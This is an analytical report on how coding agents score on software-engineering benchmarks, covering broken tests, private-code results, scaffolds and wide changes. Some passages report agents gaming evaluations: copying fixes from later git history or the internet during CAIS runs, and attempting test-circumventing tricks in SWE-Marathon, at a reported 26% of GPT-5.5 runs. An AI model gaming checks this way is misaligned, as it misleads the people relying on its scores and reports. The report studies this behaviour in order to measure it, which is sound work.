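Outside testers sometimes report higher scores than a model's developer does. CAIS scored Opus 4.6 higher than Anthropic did, and Scale scored GPT-5.4 higher than OpenAI did. Which of those two models leads also depends on who ran the test, with Opus ahead by six points in Terminus-2 and GPT-5.4 ahead by seven on Scale's leaderboard. When the GPT models had only a terminal, the smaller models' scores fell much more than the full model's.

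Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the best standardized score on Scale's leaderboard, 61.5%, which is 19 points below the best company-reported figure. Most of that gap may come from comparing different models, because the leaderboard did not include Mythos 5, Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

CAIS also collected runs in which agents found the developers' fix in later commits in the repository's git history, or searched the internet for the corrected code, instead of working out a fix themselves. CAIS then hid the original history, gave agents a copy of the project with a single commit, and blocked GitHub. It warned that other copies of the benchmark might still have the problem. CAIS does not say how often agents did this, so we can't correct the scores for it. Copying would also hide the effect of change scope, because a 20-file fix is as easy to copy from the history as a one-line fix.

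### Results on private company code

Models can't have seen the startups' code on the public internet, so these 276 tasks better show how agents do in unfamiliar projects. The table compares them with the public tasks, using the runs with low limits, as Scale does.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 23.3% | 14.9% |
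| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Every model did worse on the private code, losing about a fifth to a half of its success rate. The drop for Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the drop for GPT-5 at its high setting is too large to be. One possible cause is that the models had seen the public projects in training. Their licenses discourage companies from training on them but don't prevent it. The startups' code may also have worse documentation or involve harder tasks, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

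Newer models have scored higher on private code, but their scores vary more than on the public tasks. Wombatech's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a vendor's page that cites Scale's private leaderboard, lists 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.4% for Opus 4.5. The two were six points apart on the public tasks. One possible explanation is that Scale changed scaffolds between the two models on the private tasks, as it did for the public ones.

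### OpenAI's audit

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It then checked the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents based on Codex then investigated each of the flagged tasks in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review of the same tasks, five experienced engineers looked at each one and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

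The reviewers sorted the flaws into four types:

- The tests insist on details that the description leaves out, such as a particular way of implementing the feature.
- The description omits a requirement that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably guess.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- The description points the agent toward the wrong behavior.

The third type, weak tests, may be more common than the audit suggests. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an attempt that passes a weak test isn't recorded as a failure. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review with agents did so for only 4.1%.

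If no solution could pass the 30% of tasks that are broken, no agent could score more than 70%. Mythos 5 had the best score, 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The tests may have been too weak, or Mythos 5 may have guessed an unstated detail correctly or seen the original code.

All these flaws are more likely in wide changes, which have more behavior to describe and test. Suppose the description has a 3% chance of omitting any given behavior that the tests check. A task that tests ten behaviors then has a 26% chance of being unfair, and one that tests twenty has a 46% chance.

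Wide changes also usually create more new functions, which the tests may call by names that the description never gives. This makes wide changes look harder than they are. They can also look easier than they are when the tests cover only some of the changed files, because a partial fix can then pass.

### Refactorings that pass the tests

SWE Atlas gives some idea of how much unfinished work tests can miss. Its refactoring tasks come from 10 projects in six languages. In some, the agent must break up a long function or move duplicated code to a shared place. In others, it must change how one part of a program calls another and update every caller. The gold patches range from 35 to 2,073 lines.

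An agent's patch has to pass the tests and then meet every mandatory criterion on a list that engineers wrote for the task. Each list has about 17 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model checks the patch against them. The mandatory criteria cover whether the agent made the requested change everywhere, removed the code it replaced, and avoided mistakes such as deleting a feature instead of moving it.

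If graded by tests alone, every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared would pass 60% to 80% of the tasks. In the same minimal scaffold, the best model completed only 39% under both checks. One task came from k6, a program that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. The agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single function and delete the old code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the function but left the old procedure in place, and the new function reran the same code on every call instead of reusing the first result. A test caught the repeated work in all three attempts, but an ordinary test would not catch the leftover code, because it doesn't change what the program does.

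The second check can fail too, because language models can misjudge a patch and a criterion can be as narrow as a test. In one example from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the request is to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into "a dedicated utility function". The first criterion requires a function named `delete_custom_domain` in a particular file, but the printed request mentions neither the name nor the file. Agents may get such details separately, since 64% of the refactoring tasks come with an interface specification. Three experts reviewed every task and removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

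Success fell as the gold patch grew, but rose slightly for patches above 571 lines. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that many of the largest tasks are mass renames, which an agent can do in bulk. The agents also failed to edit some files that needed changes. Stronger models edited all the files in the gold patch more often, but in a meaningful share of attempts even the best one missed places that called the changed code.

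Scale Labs lists Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code highest, at 54.8%, with a margin of error of nearly seven points. Claude Opus 4.7 follows at 48.6%, and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 44.8%. The scaffold matters here too, as Opus 4.7 dropped to 38.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Siegel notes that agents searched, read and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their makers' own scaffolds. That extra work should help when a change has many callers to find.

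Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Across all of SWE Atlas, which also includes test-writing tasks and questions about code, models were two to three times as likely to succeed in at least one of three attempts as in all three.

### How much of the drop comes from grading

Unfair tests could sharply lower scores on wide changes even if agents handled them as well as narrow ones. Suppose agents always fail tasks with unfair tests, and these make up 15% of one-file tasks but 60% of the widest. An agent equally good at both kinds of task would then score less than half as well on the widest.

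Unfair tests are probably not enough to explain the steepest declines. In SWE-bench-Live, the resolve rate fell from 48% on the smallest patches to below 10% on patches that edit three or more files or more than 100 lines. To cause this whole drop, unfair tests would have to break at least 79% of the larger tasks, even if every small task were sound. That is more than twice the share of broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

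The decline in SWE-bench Pro itself is less steep, at least for the best early models. GPT-5 resolved 26% of all tasks and more than 10% of the widest. If 30% of all tasks and 60% of the widest were broken, unfair tests alone would have lowered its rate from 26% overall to about 15% on the widest tasks, so they could account for much of the decline. Nobody knows whether the flaws are this concentrated in the widest tasks, because OpenAI's totals combine tasks of all sizes.

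Broken tasks also distort the results more as agents improve. When the best agent scored 23%, broken tasks could explain fewer than half of its failures. Mythos 5 failed only about 20% of the tasks, which is less than the share of broken tasks, so flaws in the benchmark could explain all its failures. A breakdown of those failures by patch size might reflect where the flaws are rather than the effect of scope.

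Some of the effect of scope must be real, though. In SWE Atlas and SWE-Bench ProMax, agents edited fewer files than the developers did, and that comparison doesn't depend on the tests. ProMax also removed tests that rejected correct solutions, and the best agent still failed more than half of the tasks. Weak tests also make wide changes look easier than they are. If SWE Atlas had used only tests, its wide refactorings would have looked about as easy as an ordinary benchmark task.

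### Whole releases as tasks

SWE-EVO's changes are much wider than SWE-bench Pro's, but its repositories are small. Le and colleagues took versions of seven Python projects that matched an official release, then checked a few hundred candidates by hand and kept 48. The average gold patch edits 20.9 files and 51 functions, and the widest edits 105 files. The average repository has 78,000 lines, roughly a fifth of the average in SWE-bench.

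GPT-5.2 resolved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. A larger codebase can't explain this drop, and the agent also had the text of any issues and pull requests linked in the release notes. The number of separate changes in a release could explain all of it. If an agent had a 72.8% chance of completing each issue, independent of the others, it would complete 53% of releases with two issues, 20% of those with five, and less than 1% of those with fifteen.

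The results by task fit this explanation. For about 64% of the tasks, no combination of model and scaffold succeeded, and these tasks combined 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest tasks. SWE-EVO is therefore better evidence of how often an agent can do many jobs in a row without a mistake than of how well it coordinates one wide change.

The tasks average 81 fail-to-pass tests and 793 pass-to-pass tests each. Le and colleagues add a partial score called the fix rate, which is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch, or zero if any pass-to-pass test fails.

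In OpenHands, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each resolved one of the 48 tasks, but their fix rates were 4.7% and 2.1%. GPT-4.1 had made more progress on the tasks it failed. The fix rate is still strict, because an agent that repairs 80 tests but breaks one existing test scores zero on that task.

Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model, with 25%, but their results show two other models scoring higher in SWE-agent. GLM-4.7 resolved 39.6% of the tasks (19 of 48) in SWE-agent but only 4.2% (two) in OpenHands, and GLM-5 resolved 37.5% and 8.3%. Most of the other models scored about the same in both scaffolds, so something about OpenHands probably didn't suit the GLM models. With only 48 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 25% runs from about 15% to 39%.

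The agents also failed partly because they misread the instructions. Another language model classified the unsuccessful SWE-agent runs by cause and attributed more than 60% of GPT-5's failures to not following the instructions, though nobody has checked these labels against human judgments. Release notes are brief and assume knowledge of the project, so a developer might misread some of them too.

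### Tasks that take people weeks

SWE-Marathon estimates that its tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a C compiler in Rust, and the compiler must give the same results as an established one in 896 tests. In another, the agent builds a spreadsheet program like Excel. Agents get two to ten hours per task but aren't told the limit.

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The benchmark tests long tasks more than changes that span many files, and not all its tasks involve many files. One is to make a single small program run in fewer than 1,250 steps on an imaginary processor.

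Agents had trouble knowing whether their work was finished. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures, again with the help of a language model. In 42% the code didn't work, and in 31% the agent ran out of time. All but two of the failures showed signs of poor checking, so the agents might have found the faults before submitting their work if they had tested it better. An agent that changes many files in an existing project also needs to check its own work, since the visible tests may cover only part of the change.

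Long tasks also give agents more time to look for shortcuts. In 13.8% of all runs, the agent appeared to try to get around the task or its tests, and in 10.2% it submitted work that relied on such a trick. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 132 tricks the researchers identified resulted in a pass, because each task combines several kinds of checks. The spreadsheet task, for example, has hidden tests and an agent that tries out the finished program on screen. A benchmark with a single set of tests might have counted some of these runs as successes.

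### Wide changes in very large repositories

None of these benchmarks was designed to combine wide changes with repositories of many millions of lines. SWE-EVO has wide changes, but its largest repository has 272,000 lines. The Linux kernel benchmarks use a codebase of more than ten million lines, and most of their fixes edit one file. CodeScaleBench covers large codebases, but its published results mainly compare search tools.

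Snowflake's internal benchmark, which uses a repository of 43 million lines, comes closest. But all its tasks come from one company, and outsiders can't inspect the code or check the tests for the kinds of flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.
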